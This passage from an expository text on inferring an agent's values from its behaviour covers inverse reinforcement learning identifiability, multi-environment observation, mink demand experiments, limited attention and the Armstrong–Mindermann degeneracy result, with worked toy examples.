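The 8 points need not represent a liking for the station. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learning program that receives potential-based payoffs makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no such payoffs but starts with higher estimates of the states with high potentials. Giving a program 8 points for reaching the station therefore has the same effect on its learning as telling it at the start that the station is promising. In the terms used for Ernie's stool, the shift can move some or all of the instrumental value out of the value function and into the reward function.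 If the potential of each state equals its original value, the new value function is zero everywhere and the reward function is the one in the last column of the table, where the commuter needs no foresight because each payoff already takes later consequences into account.

### Can assumptions about the reward settle it?

One remedy is to allow fewer reward functions. Fu and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state the agent is in, not on what it does there. Their program learns two functions, one for the reward of each state and one that acts as a potential and absorbs any shaping in the data. If the environment involves no chance and the true rewards also depend only on the state, the first function recovers those rewards up to a constant and the second recovers the agent's value function. In their tests, the learnt rewards still led to good or nearly good behaviour after the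 environment changed, while those from methods without the restriction did not.

This can work because someone who valued the station in itself would stay there. Suppose the commuter can wait at the station and receives its payoff again for each period he spends there. If that payoff were 7, he would wait as long as he could. He hurries on to work instead, which fits a payoff of −1. Without the restriction, the observer could not argue this way, because she could suppose that he gets 7 for arriving at the station and −1 for waiting there. The potential rule implies these payoffs, since waiting leaves him in the same state and so gains him no points.

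Restricting payoffs to states isn't enough on its own. If the commuter can't wait, the shifted payoffs can also be written as payoffs of states, with 7 for the station, 1 for work and −8 for stopping, and they still predict the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues found the exact condition for environments without chance. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. The payoffs of states are identifiable, up to a constant, only if chains of such links connect all the states. They don't in the original commute, where the agent can reach work and the stopping place only from the station, and the station only from home. Adding points to the station and taking them off everything that follows therefore doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Being able to wait at the station adds the missing link between the station and work, because the agent can then reach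 both from the station in one step.

A more basic worry is that the restriction rules out the costs that raised this problem. In Ernie's formula, the effort of a climb belongs to the action, and two climbs that end with the same banana can differ in cost. The observer can get around this by treating "halfway up the tall box" as a state with a negative payoff, but then she has to know in advance which details of an action matter to the agent. If she leaves one out, the program will assign its cost to something else.

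Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose keeping all the reward functions that fit and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. They note that most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Suppose someone has to decide for the commuter whether to board the rerouted train, and has recorded both the original and the shifted payoffs by action. Boarding loses 1 if the original payoffs are right and nothing if the shifted ones are, while staying could lose 7. The cautious choice is therefore to board, which is wrong if the original payoffs are the true ones but limits the loss to 1.

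This works only if the candidates are not too different. If v(station) could be any number, either choice could be arbitrarily bad. Lazzati and Metelli prevent this by keeping payoffs between 0 and 1, but they acknowledge that in some problems even the best choice has an unacceptable worst case. Anyone facing such a problem needs more evidence, and Cao and colleagues show that watching the same agent in a sufficiently different environment can provide it.

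## Does it help to watch the same agent under different conditions?

An observer who has only seen the commuter on the old line can't tell whether he enjoys reaching the station or just wants to get to work. Suppose the railway sends his train to the dead end, and he knows about the change. He is still noisily rational with κ = 1. If the original payoffs are the true ones, boarding gives him a payoff of −1 and the dead end adds nothing, so he boards about 27% of the time. If boarding the train is worth 7 to him in itself, as in the shifted payoffs, he boards about 99.9% of the time. The observer would therefore learn more about which payoffs are the true ones from a few mornings on the new line than from a thousand on the old one.

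She can even work out the number she had to guess before, v(station), which is what the commuter could expect to gain from the station onwards on the old line. Boarding the rerouted train beats staying at home by 8 − v(station), and when κ is 1, this difference equals the logarithm of the odds that he boards. If he boards 27 times for every 73 times he stays, the logarithm is about −1, so v(station) is 9. That gives the original payoffs, with work worth 9. (Both of his payoffs at home could still be higher or lower by the same amount, but he makes exactly one choice there on each trip, so this would never affect what he does.)

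Changing the reward can separate explanations too. Sally's jump over the wall fitted both a cookie worth 12 with a jump costing 8 and a cookie worth 5 with a jump costing 1. If she is offered half a cookie, and it is worth half as much to her, the utility of jumping is −2 under the first explanation and 1.5 under the second, so she would jump about 12% or about 82% of the time. Changing a known cost can narrow the range of values that fit an agent's choices. Ernie's two choices showed that the banana is worth between 0 and 5 more to him than the watermelon. If he also goes for the banana when it is on a medium box that costs him 3 to climb and the watermelon is still on the short box, the difference must be at least 2.

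In a single setting, the observer learns only about a total, such as the reward minus the cost, or the value of the ride plus the value of what follows it. A new setting changes only one part of the total, so explanations that divide it differently now predict different behaviour.

### When are two environments enough?

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the observer knows exactly how an agent behaves in two environments, and its reward function is the same in both. Their earlier formula expresses each payoff in terms of the agent's behaviour and its value function, which is v in one environment and ṽ in the other. Because the payoff is the same, the two expressions must be equal, and rearranging gives

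λ log(π(a|s) / π̃(a|s)) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s)

The tildes mark the second environment. The observer knows the left-hand side from the agent's behaviour. The unknowns are the values of the *n* states in each environment, 2*n* in all. There is one equation for each of the *k* actions in each state, or *n* × *k* equations. If the equations fix one value function up to a constant, the earlier formula fixes the reward function up to a constant. Behaviour alone can't reveal that last constant, because adding the same amount to every payoff changes no choice in a task that goes on for ever.

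This works only if the environments differ in the right way. Suppose the observer's value functions are wrong by w in one environment and by w̃ in the other. She won't notice if the two errors have the same effect on the payoff she infers for every action in every state:

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this can happen only when w or w̃ is the same number in every state. In other words, where the actions lead must differ enough between the two environments that no false account of the payoffs fits both.

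Sometimes a different discount rate is enough, even in the same environment. A very impatient commuter on the old line might count a payoff one step away at only a tenth of its value. With the original payoffs, taking the train is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 to him, so he boards just under half the time. With the shifted payoffs it is worth 7.1, and he almost always boards. An impatient agent discounts what the station leads to but not what it gets immediately, so its behaviour helps to separate the two.

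Two environments can also differ enough to reveal the reward in theory but be too similar to reveal it in practice. If the railway sent only one train in a hundred to the dead end, the commuter would stay at home on about 3.7 mornings in 10,000 with the original payoffs and 3.4 with the shifted ones. An observer would need a very long time to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

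Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. They write the equations as a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, one where a random step replaced the agent's move 40% of the time and one where this happened 20% of the time.

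These results assume that the payoff of an action in a given state doesn't depend on where the action leads. If the commuter instead gets the 8 points for arriving at the station, both accounts predict that he boards the rerouted train 27% of the time. No other change to the route would distinguish the accounts either, because they would then differ only by potential shaping. A change in his patience would still distinguish them, because the added points cancel out only for the discount factor used to calculate them.

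### What stays hidden in every environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only how we write the rewards down. If we double every payoff, or add 5 to each, a perfectly rational agent behaves the same way in every environment. No behaviour can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, either. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer has seen.

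In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that happens to lie on the way. Moving the walls shows which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it must value y, and the observer also learns how that value compares with the value it places on x.

Amin and Singh can't determine the scale of the rewards because they consider perfectly rational agents. Cao and colleagues consider a noisy agent, which lets them determine the scale.

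Rolland and colleagues found that part of the reward can stay hidden however many environments the observer uses, if something in the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. The commuter may love sunny mornings, but if they are equally pleasant whether he takes the train or stays at home, they add the same amount to the value of all his plans. Watching him in rainier and drier towns wouldn't reveal whether he loves them.

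This ambiguity is harmless to anyone who only wants to predict what he does. In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, wind pushes an agent around a grid. The researchers could never identify the reward, but after observing experts under four distributions of wind, they could use any reward that fitted the experts' behavior to train a program that behaved optimally under other winds. They also studied a simulated firm whose productivity varies randomly. Observing the firm in two environments left its reward ambiguous, but was enough to predict its investments in a third, where productivity varied far more. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly. If the commuter could choose where to live, though, his liking for sun would affect his choices, because the weather he gets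 would depend on what he does.

### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can choose the conditions can learn much faster than one who has to wait for them to change. The children who put a puppet's favourite treat on the tall box were choosing the conditions. Amin and Singh show how fast an observer can learn with complete control over where each action leads.

Their method starts with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and learns which one in each pair the agent prefers by letting it stay in one or move to the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, the observer makes the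 gamble more attractive next time, and if it gambles, the observer makes the gamble less attractive. The observer can test all these states in the same environment, and each new environment halves the remaining uncertainty about each one's value.

The number of environments needed grows only as log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, about 27 environments would be enough for 1,000 states and an error of 0.01. Doubling the number of states would add only two. Amin and Singh accept that such control is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who can only choose from a given set of environments. They propose picking whichever environment is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. They tested this on mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were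 worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more practical version of the problem. Changing the environment is often easier than getting an expert's time. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can change the weight of an object itself, but needs a skilled operator to demonstrate how to move it. The paper's program selects an environment from a fixed set and asks the expert for the next demonstration there.

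The program begins with a warm-up, going through the environments in turn because it doesn't yet have enough data to choose between them. In the active phase that follows, it uses its current estimate of the reward to work out which environment would add the most information. An environment is informative about an aspect of the reward if a small change in that aspect would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. The program looks for environments that are informative about aspects on which it has little evidence so far.

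Villin and colleagues judge the inferred reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy by the expert's true reward. The transfer error is how far the policy falls short of the best one in the available environment where it does worst. They prove that this error shrinks roughly as 1/*n* after *n* rounds of demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. Cycling through the environments would give a weaker guarantee when there are many, because the program would keep returning to ones that provide no new information.

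The guarantee is weaker for environments outside the set, where there may be a further error that no number of demonstrations can remove. If a wall closes off the same square in every available maze, no demonstration can show what that square is worth, and the program may choose badly in a new maze where the square is open. Correcting this would require a set that includes mazes where the square can be reached.

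In one test, the program chose among ten randomly generated environments. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured its largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments. The table gives these shortfalls multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the "evenly different" sets, the reward learnt in one environment carried over about equally badly to all the others. In the "unevenly different" sets, it carried over well to some and badly to others.

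| How the program picked environments | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then actively | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| An earlier method that also adapts its choices | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| In turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Same environment every time | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Seeing several environments helps a great deal when they are about equally different, but choosing which ones to see then adds little. Choosing helps more when some environments are much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues report that, in a test with 100 random mazes, a program that chose its mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took them in turn did with 100. The program that chose had no warm-up, and the proof covers only the version with one, which took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The researchers think their warm-up is longer than it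 needs to be.

The active program often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued equally all the squares it could reach. But the experts in these tests were also programs, and they behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

A teacher who already knows the reward can also choose the environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and ask what a learner can find out about the weights from demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, corrections and emergency stops. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the weights ambiguous. If routes in a second environment differ in ways that routes in the first never do, some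 wrong set of weights fits all the feedback from the first environment but not the feedback from both. For example, if every route to work crosses exactly one bridge, nothing the commuter does or says about these routes will show whether he minds bridges.

How much stays ambiguous depends on the layout. In an example with two small grids, a learner who studies the first grid learns enough for both, but one who studies the second doesn't. Larian and colleagues' method first picks environments that complement each other, then picks the feedback to give in each. They tested it on ten layouts not used in the teaching. The learner's policy was optimal in simple grids and nearly optimal in grids with lava. The learner did worse when the teacher spread the same amount of feedback randomly over the layouts. With demonstrations, the method needed an average of four or five environments in the simple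 grids and five or six in the lava grids.

### Using the reward somewhere new

Most of these researchers want to use the reward in a new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where the expert's demonstrations all come from one environment and the program has to act in another. They fix an anchor, which means they assume the payoff of some action in every state, rather than trying to resolve the ambiguity. An observer who assumes that staying at home and stopping at the station are both worth 0 to the commuter gets the original payoffs, but if she assumes that stopping at the station is worth −8, she gets the shifted ones. The anchor takes the place of observations from a second environment, so a wrong anchor gives wrong payoffs.

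Even with the right anchor, a program that estimates the reward and then plans with it carries errors in the reward into the plan. Hao and colleagues propose doing both steps together, so that small errors in fitting the reward largely cancel out in the new environment. Errors about where actions lead in the old environment remain. The researchers tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with "no treatment" as the anchor. In the setting with the fewest demonstrations, the joint method cut the average squared error in its estimates of how well patients in a given state would do, from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policy hardly improved, and its shortfall from the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Better estimates of value don't always lead to better decisions, because a decision depends only on which action is ranked highest.

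### How hard will a mink push?

Researchers who study animal welfare can't ask their subjects what they want, so they vary how hard things are to get. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (*Nature*, 2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough investigated whether mink in small wire cages miss anything. Fur farmers pointed to the animals' good health and successful breeding. Critics replied that wild mink swim, explore burrows and patrol territories more than a kilometre long.

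The researchers gave each of 16 mink a standard farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six of these each held something different: a pool of water, a raised platform, an extra nest, toys, a tunnel, or objects such as traffic cones, which were replaced with new ones every day. The seventh was empty, to measure how much the mink valued extra space alone. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a door. Visits through a light door reveal little about what a mink values, so the researchers made the doors heavier to see which visits it would give up. They increased the added weight in steps from zero to 1.25 kg, with a week at each weight.

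The results form a demand curve, which plots how much of a resource an animal takes at each price. According to *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, the curve should fall only slightly for necessities and steeply for luxuries. Mason and colleagues took four measures of value from the mink's behaviour:

- elasticity, or how quickly visits fall off as the price rises;
- the reservation price, which is the heaviest door the animal will push;
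- total expenditure over the six weeks;
- consumer surplus, which is the area under the demand curve.

The pool came first on all four measures. The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of some resources for a day at a time and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but didn't rise without the extra nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues conclude that the effects of losing the pool and losing food were indistinguishable. But the test statistic in their manuscript, 2.47 for 14 animals, would normally count as a significant difference, so there may be a misprint, and the conclusion is uncertain. The mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to become more active, so some of the rise may reflect exertion.

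The agreement between the four measures matters because each can mislead. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, argue that elasticity doesn't account for how much an animal has to work to keep up its consumption, and can confuse its determination to do so with how easily it is satisfied. Suppose a mink visits a nest twice a day whatever the door weighs, but visits a pool 20 times a day through a light door and 10 times through a heavy one. The nest is more valuable by elasticity because visits to it don't fall, yet the mink pushes through a heavy door five times as often to reach the pool. Nicol and co-workers recall that the first researchers to borrow demand theory gave little thought to which aspect of behaviour mattered most, and tended to assume it was the time an animal spent on something.

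Jensen, Pedersen and Ladewig (2004), in *The use of demand functions to assess behavioural priorities in farm animals*, report other objections about the setting. Animals often work for short periods of access, which may interrupt what they are doing, and researchers test them alone, which may change what they want. Mason and colleagues' mink lived in their set-up around the clock, but alone. The same door may also take more effort for one mink to open than for another. This is a problem when comparing two mink, but less so when comparing two resources that one mink reaches through equally heavy doors.

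A demand curve also doesn't show why an animal wants something. A mink might push its way to the pool to swim, to look for prey or to cool down. *To swim or not to swim*, by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, reviews how to interpret this motivation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change what the pool offers, for example by making it too shallow to swim in.

A strong want also doesn't prove that an animal is worse off without the thing. Asher (2009) notes that applying these results assumes that animals' welfare improves when they get what they work hardest for. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an assessment for the European Commission, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) instead count a behaviour as a need only if preventing it harms the animal's welfare. This standard is closer to the cortisol test than to the door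 test. They still list the lack of open water among the hazards for farmed mink, and conclude that current cages can't prevent or substantially reduce the resulting restriction of movement.

### How well do the assumptions fit people?

All these methods assume that the agent wants the same things throughout. Over a few weeks, that is reasonable for a commuter's interest in his job. It is less so for his appetite for breakfast, which changes within the hour, or for anything he might stop wanting once he can't have it, as Elster's fox did. The more two environments differ, the more they can reveal, but the more likely moving between them is to change what a person wants. Comparing two people with different discount rates is harder still, because a patient person and an impatient one may well have different tastes too. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent as its environment changes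 over time, which they think suits economics and finance.

The methods also assume that the agent behaves nearly optimally and makes mistakes of a known kind. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model. Their results also hold for some other patterns of noise, but they leave open whether any of these describes people better. Some wrong assumptions do limited harm. If the observer thinks that κ is 1 when it is 2, she will infer payoffs half as large as the true ones but in the right proportions. Villin and colleagues prove that their transfer error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour they assume. More environments help only if the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its values.

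Finally, the observer has to know what each action leads to. In a small grid she can find out by counting, and Rolland and colleagues show how accurate her estimates must be for their test to stay valid. Nobody has a complete list of the states in a person's life, so with people she has to decide which details to leave out. The person also has to know what each action leads to, and they are likely to be wrong when the environment changes. If nobody tells the commuter that his train now goes to the dead end, he will board it as readily as before. An observer who assumes he knows will calculate that v(station) is 0 and conclude that he values the ride itself and doesn't care about work.

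## What if the agent plans badly or is misinformed?

A commuter who boards a rerouted train because nobody told him about the change may be planning well with the wrong facts. Other agents plan badly even when they are well informed. An observer who assumes that agents are well informed and plan well will misread the values of agents like these.

Suppose someone has cut steps into the back of the tall box, so that climbing it costs Ernie 3 instead of 6. The banana is on that box and the watermelon is on the short one. With his usual tastes, Ernie would now get 10 − 3 = 7 from the banana and 6 from the watermelon, so he should take the banana. The table shows four versions of Ernie who take the watermelon instead.

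| Ernie | Utility he expects from the banana | Utility he expects from the watermelon |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the steps | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Gives half weight to anything that comes after the climb | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 |
| Hasn't noticed the banana | None | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Likes bananas no more than watermelon | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 |

Only the last Ernie has a weaker taste for bananas. With these boxes, he chooses just like the Ernie who doesn't know about the steps. Both see a difference of 2 between the plans, so with κ = 1 both take the watermelon about 88% of the time. Putting both treats on the short box would tell them apart, because the steps then make no difference. The misinformed Ernie would take the banana about 95% of the time, and the one with the weaker taste would take it half the time. But the observer has little reason to try this unless she suspects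 a false belief, and she has to trust that Ernie has correct beliefs about the short box.

### Inferring the mistake along with the taste

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's mistakes as well as its tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a program models many possible agents, each with its own tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise in its choices, and calculates how likely each is to behave as the observed agent did.

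In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats at the shop instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to another branch that was slightly closer. The researchers explain her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4. Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the smaller one is available immediately, just as Alice prefers the café until she gets close to the doughnuts.

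The researchers call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee the temptation of the doughnut shop. Beth has similar tastes but foresees it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have taken it because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

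The researchers then showed the program three episodes in which an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's route. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, though the margin of error includes an even split. Neither the people nor the program assumed that the agent preferred what it chose most often.

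The program can find only the kinds of mistake its designers specified. The researchers judged its answers against people's, and they acknowledge that the field needs a better standard.

### Options the agent didn't notice

Economists can allow for inattention without a list of psychological biases. If a shopper might have noticed only what she bought, an observer can infer nothing about her preferences. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) therefore adds one assumption, that what she notices doesn't change when something she hasn't noticed goes out of stock. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results fits this assumption, because removing an item from the second page doesn't change the first.

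Suppose a shopper buys one product when a second is in stock, but switches to a third when the second sells out. The second product's disappearance changed what she noticed. If losing an unnoticed product never has that effect, she must have noticed the second before it sold out. She bought the first anyway, so she prefers it to the second. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, choices reveal no preferences beyond those shown by such switches and the chains of preferences they form.

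In one of their examples, a more obvious reading of the choices is wrong. A shopper likes four products in the order A, B, C, D, but she visits only the first aisle of the supermarket, which has room for two products. C and D go there whenever they are in stock. B can't share an aisle with D because both come in big boxes, and A goes in the first aisle only if there is space left over.

| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
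|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C, D | C |
| A, B, C | B, C | B |
| A, B | A, B | A |
| B, D | D | D |

She switches from C to B when D sells out, so she prefers C to D. When C sells out too, she switches from B to A, so she prefers B to C, and therefore B to D. An economist who assumed that she had seen every product would conclude that D is better for her than B, because she never buys B when D is in stock and buys D when the choice is between the two. Her choices don't reveal that A is her favourite, because no switch shows her turning down another product for it.

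This method relies on choices that look inconsistent. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if a shopper's choices are perfectly consistent, we can't tell from them alone whether she compared everything or noticed only what she bought.

### Any behaviour fits any values

These methods work because they allow only certain kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if she assumes nothing about how well the agent plans. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

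p(R) = π

The planner p contains all the agent's skill and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and ask whether she can work out p and the reward function R from it.

An observer can't work out what an agent values from its policy alone if she doesn't know how it plans. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. Ernie might care only about staying on the floor, but have a planner that sends him up the short box for a banana whatever he cares about. New environments don't help here, because π already specifies what the agent does in them, whereas watching the commuter on a new line could separate a liking for the station from a liking for work.

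Armstrong and Mindermann single out three explanations that fit any behaviour and that they call degenerate.

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every action is worth 0 | It would behave in the same way whatever it wanted |
| To do exactly what it does: those actions are worth 1 and all others 0 | It always picks the action with the highest immediate payoff |
| To avoid exactly what it does: those actions are worth −1 and all others 0 | It always picks the action with the lowest immediate payoff |

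The agent in the last row perfectly minimises its own reward. Sensible explanations of behaviour can be reversed in the same way. An Ernie who likes bananas and plans fairly well would act the same as an Ernie who dislikes them just as much and is equally good at getting what he doesn't want.

An observer who wants to help then can't be sure of doing it well. Armstrong and Mindermann define a helper's regret as how much worse it does for the agent than it could have done if it had known the agent's reward function. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the highest regret possible for any policy and reward function. Suppose the helper can bring Ernie a banana or a watermelon, and each is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to him. If it brings the banana, its regret could be 2,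 because he might hate bananas (−1) and love watermelon (1). If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

The general reason is that any policy lies between the best and the worst for a given reward function. If it is closer to the worst, its regret is at least half the gap between the two. If it is closer to the best, reversing the reward function swaps best and worst, so its regret under the reversed function is at least half the gap. This worst-case guarantee doesn't mean that a helper with sensible assumptions will usually do so badly.

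### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out an Ernie who hates everything he does. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and its reward function.

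Running a planner on its reward function produces the agent's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each degenerate explanation adds only a few lines of code to that description, so it is among the simplest that exist.

They argue that a sensible explanation must also specify exactly how large each bias is. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation must draw a line between mistakes and unusual tastes as well. People in different cultures draw that line differently, and the same person may move it after hearing an argument.

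The claim about degenerate explanations is proved for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They define "reasonable" only as compatible with human judgement.

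But much of the conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would still not favour it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to a program's length, so an explanation and its opposite are always about equally simple. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because running a planner that ignores its reward function takes no longer than computing the behaviour.

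### Adding assumptions about people

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which wants are likely. They see their theorem as an instance of Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

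Their poker example shows how much the inferred goal depends on these assumptions. Alice is playing against Bob and has a very strong hand, which would lose only if he held two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. Opposite goals, combined with different beliefs about his cards, can therefore lead to the same call.

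If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That would help only if the parts of the code that seem to represent cards really did, and a human brain has no labels showing what each part represents. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly.

Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions, because one has to decide which answers to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are unaware of some of their own biases.

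### Learning the biases from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers have tried to improve models of how people decide by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

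Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues still had to make some assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program is given the agent's rewards for some of the tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal. When they assumed the agent was close to optimal, they trained a neural network to plan optimally, then adjusted it to fit the agent's behaviour while also inferring the rewards.

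Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. Some of the agents were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half chose noisily. The researchers measured how much of the available reward could be collected by planning with the inferred rewards. The average was 89.5% for the program that was given some rewards and 86.4% for the one that started from the assumption that agents are near-optimal. The same kind of network reached 79.7% when agents were assumed to be noisily rational, and 67.0% when they were assumed to be perfectly rational.

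The networks planned imperfectly, though, which was a serious handicap. With a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning method reached 98.1%, while the program that knew some rewards reached 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network outweighs the gain from learning the biases. Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact method also did well with biased agents that didn't choose noisily (87.5% to 98.9%), even though it ignored their biases. But it recovered only 8.7% from an agent whose only flaw was noise, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 agents. In these grids, ignoring noise did much more damage than ignoring most systematic biases.

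The results for the perfectly rational agent also show what happens when a method doesn't assume that the agent is near-optimal. The last column gives the share of the agent's actions that each method predicted correctly after the walls moved.

| Method | Share of available reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that started from near-optimality | 88.5% | 63.6% |
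| Network with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with no starting assumption predicted the agent's actions best but learnt almost nothing about what the agent wanted. This is consistent with the theorem, because a wrong planner and a wrong reward function can together produce the right behaviour. All the prediction scores are fairly low, partly because several actions are often equally good.

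### Treating thought as a cost

Many apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because thinking and looking take effort. Suppose Ernie thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the tall box has steps. If he looked and found them, he would switch to the banana and gain 1, so looking is worth 0.2 to him on average. If the effort of walking round the box outweighs that gain, he is right not to look, even though he will sometimes miss a better treat. His behaviour is rational once the formula includes that effort.

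This explains some errors without giving up the assumption of rationality, but it adds another cost that the observer can't see. Ernie would behave the same way whether he found looking tiresome or was careless. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test of whether people acquire costly information optimally. In simple experiments, people adjusted their attention to the incentives as the theory predicts. But Caplin and Dean also show that choices reveal the costs of attention only within limits.

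Armstrong and Mindermann also object to inferring how people plan by treating many biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environments where humans evolved. This would be extremely difficult in practice, and it would assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they don't.

### When mistakes are informative

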